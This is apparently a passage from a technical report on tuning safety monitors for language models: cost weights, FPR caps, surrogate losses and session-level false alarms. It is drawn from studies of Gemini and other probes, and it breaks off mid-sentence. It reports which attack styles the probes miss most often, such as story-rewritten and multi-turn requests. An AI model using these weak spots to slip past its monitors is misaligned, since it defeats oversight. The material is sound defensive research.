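Improving the monitor also has different effects under the cost-sensitive rule and under a cap on the FPR. In the earlier simulation, where the centres of the two bell curves are 2 apart, a monitor with a cutoff of 10 has an FPR of 1.6% and misses 56% of harmful exchanges. If a better probe moves the centres to 4 apart, the cost-sensitive rule lowers the FPR to 0.5% and the miss rate to 8%. A cap of 1.6% would lower the miss rate further, to 3%, but would leave the FPR unchanged for users.

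Assigning a cost to undecided exchanges can also limit how many a monitor leaves undecided, which error caps alone do not. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) studies a classifier that may decline to decide at a fixed cost *c*, when either error costs 1. The best rule flags items whose probability of being harmful is above 1 − *c*, clears those below *c* and defers the rest. When the two errors have different costs, the operator defers if a second check costs less than either flagging or clearing would on average. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, and a second check costs a twentieth as much as a false alarm, the operator defers at probabilities from 0.005% to 95%. In the four-kinds example at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, A, B and C would all go to the second check, together about 5% of traffic.

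### The weights in Google DeepMind's Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes that Google uses to guard Gemini, set their thresholds with weights on the two errors. Their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The data fall into three groups:

- **Ordinary traffic:** short coding and chat prompts, and coding prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens.
- **Hard negatives:** short security questions that experts selected, and synthetic conversations about security that never turn malicious.
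- **Attacks:** short requests, requests buried in long code, conversations that escalate over several turns, short requests altered with known jailbreaks, and short requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories.

Each probe's threshold was chosen to minimize weighted error on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 2 for false alarms on hard negatives and 5 for misses. These weights were chosen so that the probe would almost never flag ordinary prompts, though occasional flags on hard negatives were acceptable.

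Misses originally had a weight of 1. That gave few false alarms but what the researchers called "extremely high" miss rates, so they raised the weight to 5. The table shows the selected probe's test results under both weightings. The last column shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers instructed to classify the same prompts. The model has no threshold to adjust, so its errors are the same under both weightings.

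| Test data | Probe, misses weighted 5 | Probe, misses weighted 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.23% | 0.37% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% | 14.09% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 9.96% | 6.06% |
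| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 39.38% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 7.67% | 8.74% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 42.46% | 69.61% | 20.65% |

With the lower weight on misses, the probe flagged less than a third as many ordinary short prompts and missed about twice as many short attacks. The threshold may not account for all of the change. The researchers trained each probe 100 times from different random starts and kept the version with the lowest weighted error, so the two columns may describe different versions. The percentages for multi-turn hard negatives are also imprecise because they appear to come from only 61 conversations, where one extra flag adds 1.6 points.

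Which monitor looks better also depends on the weights. Flash has the lower overall weighted error when misses are weighted 5 (2.04%, versus 2.64% for the probe), but the probe has the lower error when misses are weighted 1 (0.88%, versus 1.32% for Flash). Choosing between them therefore requires deciding how much a miss matters, unless the probe's much lower running cost is reason enough to choose it.

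Kramár and colleagues sometimes used hard limits on the FPR instead, but found them too confusing because of discontinuities. For example, a probe with an FPR of 0.99% passes a 1% limit and one with 1.01% fails, though the two are practically the same. Weights avoid this problem, which matters when researchers compare hundreds of probes but matters less to an operator setting one threshold for one probe.

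The researchers settled on the weight of 5 after seeing the results with a weight of 1, so the weights are not an independent estimate of how bad each error is. This is a reasonable way to choose weights, because people often judge a pair of error rates more easily than an abstract ratio. But it means the weighted error mostly measures how well a monitor satisfies the researchers' preferences.

### From weights on rates to prices per event

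A weight on an error rate is not a price for one error, because the two rates divide by different totals. To convert the weights, the operator has to know which data each one covers. All nine datasets enter the loss. As printed, the formula appears to weight each dataset separately, but the published test errors match only if the errors are first averaged within each of the three groups. For the selected probe, the averages are 0.97% for ordinary traffic, 9.1% for hard negatives and 16.5% for attacks. This gives

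(50 × 0.97% + 2 × 9.1% + 5 × 16.5%) / 57 ≈ 2.6%,

in line with the published 2.64%. Weighting the nine datasets separately would give 4.2%.

The relevant ratio is therefore 50 to 5 between the average FPR on ordinary traffic and the average miss rate. Setting those weights equal to the terms of the expected cost gives

c_FN / c_FP = (5 / 50) × (1 − π) / π.

At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the weights make one miss as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. This holds even though the weight of 50 on false alarms seems to favour users, because harmless exchanges are far more common than harmful ones.

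| Prevalence | False alarms per miss, misses weighted 5 | False alarms per miss, misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Fixed weights on error rates behave like a cap on an error rate when prevalence changes. The threshold stays the same, but how much each miss counts relative to each false positive changes. An operator who wants to keep that ratio constant has to change the weights whenever prevalence changes.

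The penalty for each false alarm on a hard negative depends on how common such requests are. With weights of 2 for hard negatives and 50 for ordinary prompts, interrupting a security professional counts 25 times less than interrupting anyone else only if hard negatives and ordinary prompts are equally common. If hard negatives are 1% of harmless traffic, each false alarm on one counts about four times as much as a false alarm on an ordinary prompt. The two count equally when hard negatives make up about 4%. Kramár and colleagues do not give the share in Gemini's traffic, so nobody outside Google can tell whether the weights favour security professionals or disadvantage them.

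The two columns of probe results also show when the stricter threshold, set with a weight of 1, is better than the looser one, set with a weight of 5. If all prompts resembled the short test sets, the stricter threshold would avoid about 4,900 false alarms in a million exchanges with 100 attacks, but would let through about 8 more attacks. It is therefore better only if one missed attack does less harm than roughly 600 false alarms.

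### When nobody knows the prices

The usual objection to cost-sensitive classification is that operators do not know the costs. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) concludes that expected cost is an inappropriate or infeasible measure for medical screening, where errors cause anxiety and pain that are hard to express as a number. Li and colleagues call it "ethically impossible" to put a cost on telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. They also list many studies in medicine, food safety and climate prediction that used arbitrary costs.

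A range of error costs is often enough to choose a classifier. In an example from Provost and Fawcett, harmless cases are five times as common as harmful ones, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a miss costs $200 to $250. These ranges correspond to ROC slopes between 0.2 and 0.5, and the same classifier is best throughout. For slopes between 0.5 and 3, three different classifiers are each best over part of the range. Similarly, with the Gemini figures, an operator who thinks a miss is 100 to 500 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the stricter of the two thresholds, but a range of 100 to 10,000 is too wide to determine which threshold is better.

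Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, plot this comparison for all prices at once. Their horizontal axis combines price and prevalence into one number between 0 and 1:

*x* = π × c_FN / (π × c_FN + (1 − π) × c_FP).

The vertical axis shows the expected cost as a share of the worst possible cost, calculated as *x* × miss rate + (1 − *x*) × FPR. Each threshold is a straight line from its FPR at *x* = 0 to its miss rate at *x* = 1, and the best threshold at any *x* is the one with the lowest line. For short prompts and attacks, the lines for the two Gemini thresholds cross at *x* = 0.057. A weight of 5 gives *x* = 0.091 and a weight of 1 gives *x* = 0.020, which are on either side of the crossing.

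The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model in the same comparison, both flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but Flash-Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks, compared with 8.58% for the probe. On those two sets, Flash-Lite can't be the better choice, however the two kinds of error are weighted.

Cost curves also show when a monitor is not worth using. Drummond and Holte approximately repeated published experiments on sonar data and found that, at two of the four cost ratios tested, putting every example in the same class would have cost less than using any of the trained classifiers. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the four-kinds monitor is worth using only if a miss is between about 50 and 120,000 times as costly as a false alarm. The operator should flag nothing if the ratio is below that range and flag everything if it is above.

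Catastrophic harms can exceed the upper limit. Anthropic's estimates of the risk from biological weapons span a factor of 400, and with a range that wide, one miss could be as bad as anywhere from 2,500 to 1,000,000 false alarms. The operator should flag A, B and C at the lower end and all traffic on the subject at the upper end. Averaging doesn't help much, because the highest estimates dominate the average. Sensitivity analysis cannot resolve a disagreement this large, but it shows what the disagreement is about. Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 makes sense near the top of such a range but is hard to justify near the bottom.

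Assigning a single cost to each type of error also doesn't show who is harmed. The user bears most of the harm from a false alarm, other people bear most of the harm from a miss, and the operator bears a little of both. An operator that counts only its own losses will probably set the cost of a miss too low. Expected cost also ignores how losses are distributed, so a threshold can have a low expected cost while it blocks the same few biologists every day. Drummond and Holte mention a related difficulty in medicine, where the costs of an error differ from patient to patient. Setting separate costs for different groups helps when the operator can identify the groups. Otherwise, the operator can cap the FPR within each field to protect people whose losses would be overlooked in a total.

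Using a range of prices doesn't answer the moral objection to weighing a death against an interrupted afternoon. The reply, as with caps, is that any threshold makes that comparison anyway. For example, *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a guard for AI agents that executes an action, refuses it or asks the user. Operators set its threshold by hand, from experience and judgement. They never write down a price, but their choice still determines how many unnecessary interruptions they accept to stop one more harmful action.

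This reply is weaker than it seems. An operator who has never measured the prevalence or the ROC curve does not know what error costs the cap implies, so they cannot be said to endorse them. A cap may also be a promise to users that the operator means to keep even when breaking it would lower the total cost.

The ratios that thresholds imply can still reveal inconsistencies, even if the operator doesn't know the right ratio. Suppose a company runs similar monitors for the same harm on two products, and their thresholds imply that a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms on the first product and 1,000 on the second. Raising the second monitor's threshold slightly would avoid about 1,000 false alarms for each extra miss. Lowering the first monitor's threshold enough to add 1,000 false alarms would catch about five more harmful exchanges. Together, these changes would catch about four more harmful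 exchanges with the same total number of false alarms, which is an improvement however the company weighs misses against false alarms.

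## Whether the asymmetry belongs in the training loss or in the threshold

A developer can make a probe favour one error over the other during training, by weighting mistakes on harmful examples more heavily than mistakes on harmless ones, or after training, by moving the threshold without changing the scores. With a flexible enough probe and unlimited data, both methods lead to the same decisions. A linear probe is much less flexible, so the choice of method can change which exchanges it flags.

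### Why training minimises a substitute

The number of errors changes in whole-number steps, and minimising it takes far too much computation for many kinds of classifier. Developers instead use surrogate losses, which are usually convex and so have no false minima for training to get stuck in.

Let *t* be the probe's score before the sigmoid, so that a positive *t* means "flag". The table shows two common surrogates.

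| Loss | On a harmful example | On a harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (cross-entropy) | ln(1 + e^(−*t*)) | ln(1 + e^*t*) |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − *t*) | max(0, 1 + *t*) |

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when minimizing such a surrogate loss also minimizes the error rate. Let *p* again be the probability that an exchange is harmful. The result holds when the surrogate is classification-calibrated, meaning that the score with the lowest expected loss is positive whenever *p* is above 1/2 and negative whenever *p* is below 1/2. A convex loss that treats the two classes as mirror images meets this condition exactly when it is differentiable at a score of zero and slopes downward there. Both losses in the table meet it.

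### The condition for unequal costs

That result treats both errors as equally bad. Scott (2018), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, extended it to a probe that should flag an exchange when *p* exceeds some other threshold *a*, such as the one that the costs of the two errors imply. Let L₁ be the loss on harmful examples and L₀ the loss on harmless ones, both convex and with a definite slope at zero. The expected loss of giving score *t* to an exchange is

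*p* L₁(*t*) + (1 − *p*) L₀(*t*).

Because this is convex in *t*, its slope at zero shows on which side the minimum lies. The slope is

*p* L₁′(0) + (1 − *p*) L₀′(0).

The slope must be negative when *p* > *a*, so that the best score is positive, and positive when *p* < *a*. Setting *p* to 1 and then to 0 gives the first two requirements below. Because the slope is linear in *p*, it must be zero at *p* = *a*, which gives the third.

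L₁′(0) < 0,  L₀′(0) > 0,  *a* L₁′(0) + (1 − *a*) L₀′(0) = 0.

Conversely, any pair of losses that meets these requirements has the right slope at every *p*.

The weighted logistic loss multiplies the loss on harmful examples by 1 − *a* and the loss on harmless ones by *a*. Its slopes at zero are −(1 − *a*)/2 and *a*/2, and

*a* × (−(1 − *a*)/2) + (1 − *a*) × *a*/2 = 0.

If a miss is as bad as 999 false alarms, *a* is 0.1%, and the weights are 0.999 and 0.001.

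Developers often weight the classes so that harmful and harmless examples count equally in total. Scott points out that such weights usually do not match how the operator weighs misses against false alarms. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, then under the condition, balancing the classes sets *a* to 0.01%, which treats a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who balanced the classes only to help training may not have intended that ratio.

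For any loss that meets the condition, Scott proves a bound of the form

ψ(R(*f*) − R\*) ≤ R_L(*f*) − R_L\*.

Here R(*f*) is the expected weighted error of the probe *f*, with the weights on the two types of error scaled to add up to 1, and R_L(*f*) is its expected surrogate loss. The starred terms are the lowest values any function could reach. The function ψ is zero at zero and increases from there, so a probe whose expected loss is close to the minimum also has a weighted error close to the minimum. For the weighted hinge loss, ψ(*e*) = *e*, so the excess weighted error is never larger than the excess loss.

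The guarantee is much weaker for the weighted logistic loss. Suppose *a* is 0.1% and one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. Flagging nothing then has an average cost of about 0.0001 per exchange. To guarantee an excess cost of at most a tenth of that, training would have to come within about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the lowest possible loss, which is roughly 1/13,000 of the loss of a probe that gives every exchange the same score. The bound allows for the worst possible traffic, so real probes will usually do better, but it gives an operator little practical assurance.

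### One probe for every threshold, or one for each

The two losses also differ in what their scores mean. The score that minimises the unweighted logistic loss is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds of harm. An operator can recover *p* from it and apply any threshold. For *a* = 0.1%, the operator flags scores above −6.9. If the operator later decides a miss is only 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff moves to −2.9. Weighting the loss adds the same constant, ln((1 − *a*)/*a*), to every ideal score, so it is equivalent to moving the threshold here.

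The score that minimises the weighted hinge loss is 1 when *p* is above *a* and −1 when it is below. An ideal hinge probe trained for *a* = 0.1% therefore gives the same score to an exchange with a 0.4% chance of being harmful and one with a 90% chance. Changing the threshold later cannot separate them, so a new cost ratio requires a new probe. This is a serious drawback for an operator who wants one threshold for sending exchanges to a second check and a higher one for blocking them.

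### What changes when the probe is linear

All of these results compare the probe with the best function of any form. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, and the best rule may not have that form. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2021) studies what calibrated losses guarantee when the classifier is restricted in this way.

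A restricted classifier often has to get some exchanges wrong in order to get others right, so the loss has to weigh those mistakes correctly. Suppose that the two errors are equally bad, and that a probe must wrongly clear either an exchange with a 60% chance of being harmful or one with a 90% chance. The wrong decision raises the chance of an error by |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the probability that the exchange is harmful. The increase is 0.2 for the first exchange and 0.8 for the second, so the second mistake is four times as bad. The hinge loss gives the same ratio, but the logistic loss makes the second mistake about 18 times as bad, and the squared loss makes it 16 times as bad. A probe trained with either of those two losses may make many mistakes of the first kind to avoid one of the second.

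Kitagawa and colleagues prove that, among the common surrogate losses, only the hinge loss leads to the best available classifier when the classifier is restricted only in which sets of inputs it may flag. In their smallest example, the inputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the ideal rule flags 0 and 2. If a classifier that flags one input must also flag every larger input, the best it can do is flag only 2. Minimising the hinge loss finds this rule, but minimising the exponential loss leads to flagging all three inputs. The same results hold when errors are weighted differently.

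Even the hinge loss is not guaranteed to find the best available rule when the scores must follow a set formula, such as a linear one. Kitagawa and colleagues' condition for the guarantee requires the allowed functions to include ones that jump straight from −1 to 1 at the edge of the flagged set. Linear scores change gradually, so they don't meet this condition. In the paper's three-input example, minimising the hinge loss over linear functions gives a worse rule than the best linear one. No common convex loss is therefore guaranteed to find the best rule for a linear probe, however much data there is.

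### An example in which no threshold is good enough

Suppose a linear probe uses two features of an exchange: how much security content it has, from 0 to 2, and whether it contains encoded text, 0 or 1. The traffic is about a million exchanges of four invented kinds, and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The last two columns give the probabilities the probe assigns after training with the logistic loss, first with equal weights and then with harmful examples weighted 1,000.

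| Kind | Security content | Encoded text | Exchanges | Harmful | True probability | Probe, equal weights | Probe, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0 | 0 | 970,000 | 20 | 0.002% | 0.001% | 1.9% |
| Security study | 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.19% | 32% |
| Attack planning | 2 | 0 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 24% | 92% |
| Encoded | 0 | 1 | 20,000 | 30 | 0.15% | 0.15% | 60% |

The right threshold on the true probability is about 0.1%, so the operator should flag attack planning and encoded exchanges. The probe trained with equal weights scores security study above encoded text, so any threshold that catches the encoded exchanges also flags 10,000 exchanges from people studying security. The weighted probe, with its threshold at 50%, flags only attack planning and encoded exchanges. Its false alarms and misses together are as bad as about 41,000 false alarms, compared with about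 50,000 for the equal-weight probe at its best threshold.

The ranking changes because a linear probe raises the log-odds by the same amount for each step in security content, while in this traffic the actual log-odds rise by 1.6 at the first step and 9.6 at the second. Any linear fit is a compromise between the two, and the loss weights determine which compromise training produces.

### When milder training weights work better

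*Considering Cost Asymmetry in Learning Classifiers* (Bach, Heckerman and Horvitz, 2006) analysed linear classifiers whose features follow Gaussian distributions or mixtures of them. It found that when the operator's cost ratio is extreme, the ratio used in training should almost always be milder, so the example does not show that developers should always train with the operator's costs. Training with extreme weights makes the classifier's direction depend almost entirely on how one class is spread out, and in some cases the classifier does worse than flagging everything or nothing.

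Whether a ratio is extreme depends on prevalence as well as on how much worse one error is than the other. In the traffic above, only 66 exchanges in a million are harmful, so with equal weights the harmless class has about 15,000 times the total weight of the harmful one. Weighting harmful examples by 1,000 reduces that to about 15 times. Heavy weights can therefore make training more balanced when harmful examples are rare, but the same weights would heavily skew training on a balanced set.

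Bach and colleagues also compared three procedures on 11 data sets, using support vector machines, which minimise the hinge loss. They tried 1,000 cost ratios on each data set. In the first procedure, they trained a classifier with the operator's costs and left its threshold unchanged. In the second, they trained it the same way, then reset the threshold on held-out data. In the third, they also tried many training ratios and kept the best combination of ratio and threshold.

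Resetting the threshold never made results significantly worse on any data set, and sometimes it helped a lot. On one artificial data set, at one cost ratio, it cut the expected cost from 0.37 to about 0.015. Trying other training ratios brought a further significant gain on eight of the 11 data sets, but only for between 4% and 26% of the cost ratios. On one data set, it made results slightly worse for 5% of them. These data sets have at most 34 features, far fewer than a probe has, so the size of the gains may not carry over to probes. It probably still makes sense to set the threshold on held-out data first, then test whether different training weights improve the result.

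Probes take little computation to train, so trying several weights is practical. Cunningham and colleagues report testing several variants at once on the same freshly computed activations. But a developer who picks the best of many variants on one held-out sample will tend to pick one that scored well partly by chance, and so needs new harmless examples to set the final threshold.

### When class weights stop mattering

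Weighting errors differently in the training loss can also have no lasting effect when the probe can separate the training examples perfectly, which is easy when it has many inputs. Cunningham and colleagues count about 188,000 inputs for a probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Unless the examples line up in some special way, a linear probe of that size can separate any 188,000 of them, even if their labels are random.

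*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that on separable data, multiplying all the probe's weights by a large constant lowers the loss without changing any decision. Training therefore keeps increasing the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that the probe's direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of both classes. This holds for the logistic loss and any other loss with an exponential tail.

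Class weights do not change that boundary. Let *m* be an example's margin, meaning its score counted as positive when it is on the correct side. For a large margin the logistic loss is about e^(−*m*), and multiplying it by a weight *v* gives

*v* e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − ln *v*)).

A weight of 1,000 has the same effect as subtracting 6.9 from the margin. That matters a lot when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 700. The effect fades slowly because margins grow only with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

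Experiments in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) show the same pattern. On separable data, logistic regression and a small neural network ended up at the maximum-margin boundary regardless of the weights. On data that a straight line could not separate, the weights still affected logistic regression after 10,000 passes through the data, but no longer affected the neural network, which could separate the classes. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) also shows that when only part of the data is separable, the weights still determine the solution on the rest.

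A developer can preserve the effect of the class weights by stopping training early, penalising large probe weights, or changing the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that class weights keep their influence if the loss falls off as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. With a loss of 1/*m*³, for example, a weight of 1,000 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 10, which has the same relative effect on large margins as on small ones. Moving the threshold works in every case, as long as the developer sets it on held-out data. A probe that separates the classes in the training data has an FPR of zero there, which cannot be used to estimate its FPR on future traffic.

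### Training for the low end of the FPR range

Under a 1% cap on false alarms, only the leftmost hundredth of the ROC curve matters. The area under that part, called the partial area, reflects how often a harmful exchange scores higher than a harmless one, counting only the top-scoring 1% of harmless exchanges. A developer can train on this directly by minimising

Σ ln(1 + e^(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))),

where *s*ᵢ is the score of a harmful exchange, *s*ⱼ is the score of a harmless exchange in the top 1%, and the sum covers all such pairs. For a linear probe the problem remains convex. Harikrishna Narasimhan and Shivani Agarwal developed a method of this kind for support vector machines in 2013.

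This approach has a weakness: it uses few harmless examples. With 10,000 of them and a 1% cap, only 100 count at any moment. If 0.5% of the examples labelled harmless are really harmful, and the probe correctly gives them high scores, they could make up half of those 100. Training would then push down the scores of harmful content. Label errors can also damage training with asymmetric losses more generally. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) constructs a case in which a linear classifier trained on noisy labels with an asymmetric loss gets more than half of the correctly labelled examples wrong, while a symmetric loss cannot do that badly.

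A second approach builds the cap into training. Philippe Rigollet and Xin Tong showed in 2011 how to minimise a convex loss on one class while keeping the convex loss on the other below a limit. The hinge loss on a harmless exchange is at least 1 whenever the probe flags it, so keeping the average hinge loss below 1% also keeps the FPR below 1%. However, exchanges the probe does not flag can also add to the average loss. A probe that gives every harmless exchange a score of −0.99 flags none of them, yet its average hinge loss is exactly 1%. The limit is therefore stricter than a 1% cap on the FPR, which can reduce detections. The developer can recover some of them by using held-out data to lower the threshold after training, so even a probe trained under a cap benefits from setting the threshold separately.

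### A loss that concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens

The training loss in Cunningham and colleagues' system is asymmetric in a different way. Their labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe scores every token, and one high score is enough to raise an alarm. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful. If every token gets its exchange's label, the ordinary logistic loss pushes the score on the harmless opening towards 50%.

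Their loss avoids this by giving more weight to tokens with higher scores:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ × ℓ(*y*, *z*ₜ),  with  *w*ₜ = e^(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(*z*ₛ/τ).

Here *y* is the label of the exchange, ℓ is the logistic loss, and *z*ₜ is the probe's score at token *t*, averaged over the last 16 tokens. The weights *w*ₜ come from a softmax, so they add up to 1. The temperature τ, which the developers set to 1, controls how much more weight high scores get.

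If an exchange has 1,000 token scores, one at 4 and the rest at −4, the softmax gives the high score 75% of the total weight.

| The exchange is really | Loss with equal weights on all tokens | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.02 | 3.01 |
| Harmful | 4.01 | 1.02 |

In the harmless exchange, the one confident mistake raises the loss to about 136 times what it would be with equal weights. This matches how the probe is used, since that one score would stop the reply. In the harmful exchange, the 999 low scores matter much less than under equal weights, because a single high score is enough to catch it. Weighting by the score's absolute value would not work, because it would penalise the probe for being confident that a harmless opening is harmless.

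This asymmetry is between tokens, not between misses and false alarms. If every token in an exchange has the same score, the formula reduces to the ordinary logistic loss, which treats a miss and a false alarm alike. The loss therefore cannot replace a decision about how serious each kind of error is, and Cunningham and colleagues still set the threshold after training.

The loss was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak the system, with every probe's threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. Probes with neither the softmax weights nor the averaging over 16 tokens let the most attacks through. Either change alone helped, and both together worked best, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. Because every version flagged the same share of WildChat, the improvement cannot come from a more lenient threshold, so the new loss must have made the probes better at ranking harmful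 exchanges above harmless ones.

However, the test used a fixed collection of attacks, and an equal flag rate on WildChat does not mean that the probe treats every group of users equally. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate language-model classifiers did. Penalising confident false alarms during training did not remove the hard negatives.

### The limiting case, and what is guaranteed

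As τ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the highest-scoring token, and the loss becomes the logistic loss of the maximum score. As τ grows, the weights approach equality. The maximum is the more natural target because it determines whether the system raises an alarm. It is also easier to analyze, since each exchange then has one score and the results for the logistic loss apply directly if the probe is flexible enough.

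The maximum is harder to train on. In a harmful exchange, each training step adjusts only the score of the token that currently scores highest, even if the harmful passage is somewhere else. The loss on such an exchange is also not convex, so training can settle on the wrong token. Cunningham and colleagues tested two similar methods. One uses the highest score so far as the prediction at each token, and the other moves gradually from ordinary scores to that running maximum during training. The softmax loss with averaging let fewer attacks through than either method.

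Cunningham and colleagues state no calibration guarantee for the softmax loss, and there seems to be no published one for this exact formula. The theorems for ordinary surrogates do not cover it, because they assume one score per item. A limited guarantee does follow from a short calculation. Take an exchange of *T* tokens that is harmful with probability *p*. If a token's score corresponds to a probability *q*, its expected logistic loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at least 2(*p* − *q*)². The highest-scoring token always has a weight of at least 1/*T*. So if the expected loss on the whole exchange exceeds its minimum by *e*, the probability *q* at the highest-scoring token satisfies

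|*p* − *q*| ≤ √(*T* × *e* / 2).

As *e* approaches zero, the highest score approaches the true probability of harm, and any threshold on it leads to the right decision. A flexible enough probe could reach this minimum, for instance by scoring every token very low except the last, where it outputs its actual estimate.

This guarantee is of little use for a real probe. With 20,000 tokens, the excess loss would have to be no more than 10⁻⁸ to ensure that *q* is within one percentage point of *p*, and a linear probe may never get close to the minimum. The calculation also shows that the loss does not favour an early alarm over a late one, though a system that stops replies while they are being written depends on early alarms. The guarantee also applies to the scores used in training, which average the last 16 tokens equally, while the deployed probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens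 more weight. The developer therefore has to measure both error rates on the scores that the deployed system computes.

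## Counting errors over tokens, sessions and successive checks

A probe scores every token, and a single alarm can stop a user's session, so an error rate that looks negligible per token can be intolerable per session. The effect of an error also depends on whether the alarm stops the user or only leads to a second check. A budget therefore has to be defined for a specific unit, such as a token or a session, and for a specific point in the system.

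### From tokens to sessions

Suppose each token in a harmless session has a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off a false alarm. As with an attacker's repeated attempts, a session of *n* independent tokens has at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*,

where *p* is the chance per token. For 20,000 tokens this is 1 − 0.99999^20,000, or about 18%. Sessions of that length are ordinary: the median in the test set of Alfano and colleagues is about 19,200 tokens.

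Tokens in a conversation are not independent, but Gao gives limits that hold anyway. The chance of at least one false alarm is between *p* and *n* × *p*. It equals *p* if the tokens all raise the alarm together or not at all, and *n* × *p* if no session has more than one false alarm. For the 20,000-token session, the limits are 0.001% and 20%.

| Tokens in the session | Chance of a false alarm if tokens are independent | Highest possible chance |
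|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 20,000 | 18% | 20% |
| 200,000 | 86% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 100% |

Larger units compound in the same way. In Gao's example, a 5% FPR per request becomes 40% for a task with ten independent requests.

False alarms tend to come in runs, because a passage that resembles an attack raises the scores of many neighbouring tokens. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 tokens, a 20,000-token session has 0.2 false alarms on average. If they come in runs of ten, there are 0.02 runs per session, so about 2% of sessions have an alarm, compared with 18% if the alarms were independent. The per-token rate is the same in both cases, so an operator cannot use it alone to predict how many sessions the monitor will interrupt.

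Measuring sessions directly is safer. The operator takes the highest score in each harmless session and sets the threshold from those maxima, which already reflect any dependence between tokens. The umbrella algorithm then works as before, with sessions in place of exchanges, as long as the sessions are independent.

Even a cap on the per-session FPR can leave some users with far more false alarms than others. Suppose 90% of sessions have 2,000 tokens, 10% have 200,000, and errors are independent across tokens. A threshold that flags 1% of all sessions would flag about 0.1% of the short ones and 9% of the long ones. People who leave an agent working all day would get nearly all the interruptions, and they also have the most work to lose. An operator can avoid this by capping the FPR separately for each range of session lengths.

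### Smoothing scores over tokens

Averaging scores over neighbouring tokens reduces false alarms from stray high scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use a 16-token average in training. If harmless tokens usually score −4 and the threshold is 0, one stray token that scores 20 raises this average only to (20 − 15 × 4) / 16 = −2.5, too low to trigger an alarm. Sixteen harmful tokens in a row with scores of 4 would average 4 and trigger one.

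If the noise in each token's score were independent, averaging 16 scores would cut its standard deviation to a quarter. With bell-shaped noise, a threshold about 4.3 standard deviations above the usual level gives one false alarm per 100,000 tokens. After averaging, the same threshold is about 17 standard deviations above that level, and noise would almost never reach it. Averaging helps much less with hard negatives. A defender's question about malware may score high for a whole paragraph, which would keep the average high too.

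Too much smoothing hides short harmful passages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that windows of around 16 tokens worked best and that much shorter or longer ones missed more attacks. Their deployed probe uses an exponential running average, which stores only one number between tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used such an average in their earlier study, giving half the weight to the newest score and half to the previous average. If all earlier scores were 0, one token that scores 1 brings the average to 0.5, two in a row bring it to 0.75 and three to 0.875. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe would raise an alarm only after three such tokens in a row.

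Kramár and colleagues measured how the choice of averaging affects probe performance on long inputs. The table compares four probes, each using one threshold for both short and long prompts.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Highest single-token scores | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
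| Highest exponential moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The probe that relied on single tokens looked acceptable on short prompts but flagged most of the long ones. The probe that averaged over the whole prompt raised almost no false alarms but missed almost every long attack. The ten-token average avoided both failures. The averaging rule may not explain all of the gap, because the four probes also differ in design. Another probe that used single-token maxima flagged only 1.85% of long prompts.

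### Reflection AI's cyber probe

Alfano and colleagues' probe, published in November 2026, is the most detailed example of a budget set per session. It monitors whether Beam, a language model from Reflection AI, helps with cyberattacks. A language-model judge divided each training session into chunks (stretches of text with a single request, action or explanation) and labelled each one harmful or harmless. The training set has about a million chunks.

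Harmless user requests and harmless model replies have different ranges of scores, so the researchers gave each its own threshold. They set the thresholds in two steps, using validation sessions that the probe had not trained on:

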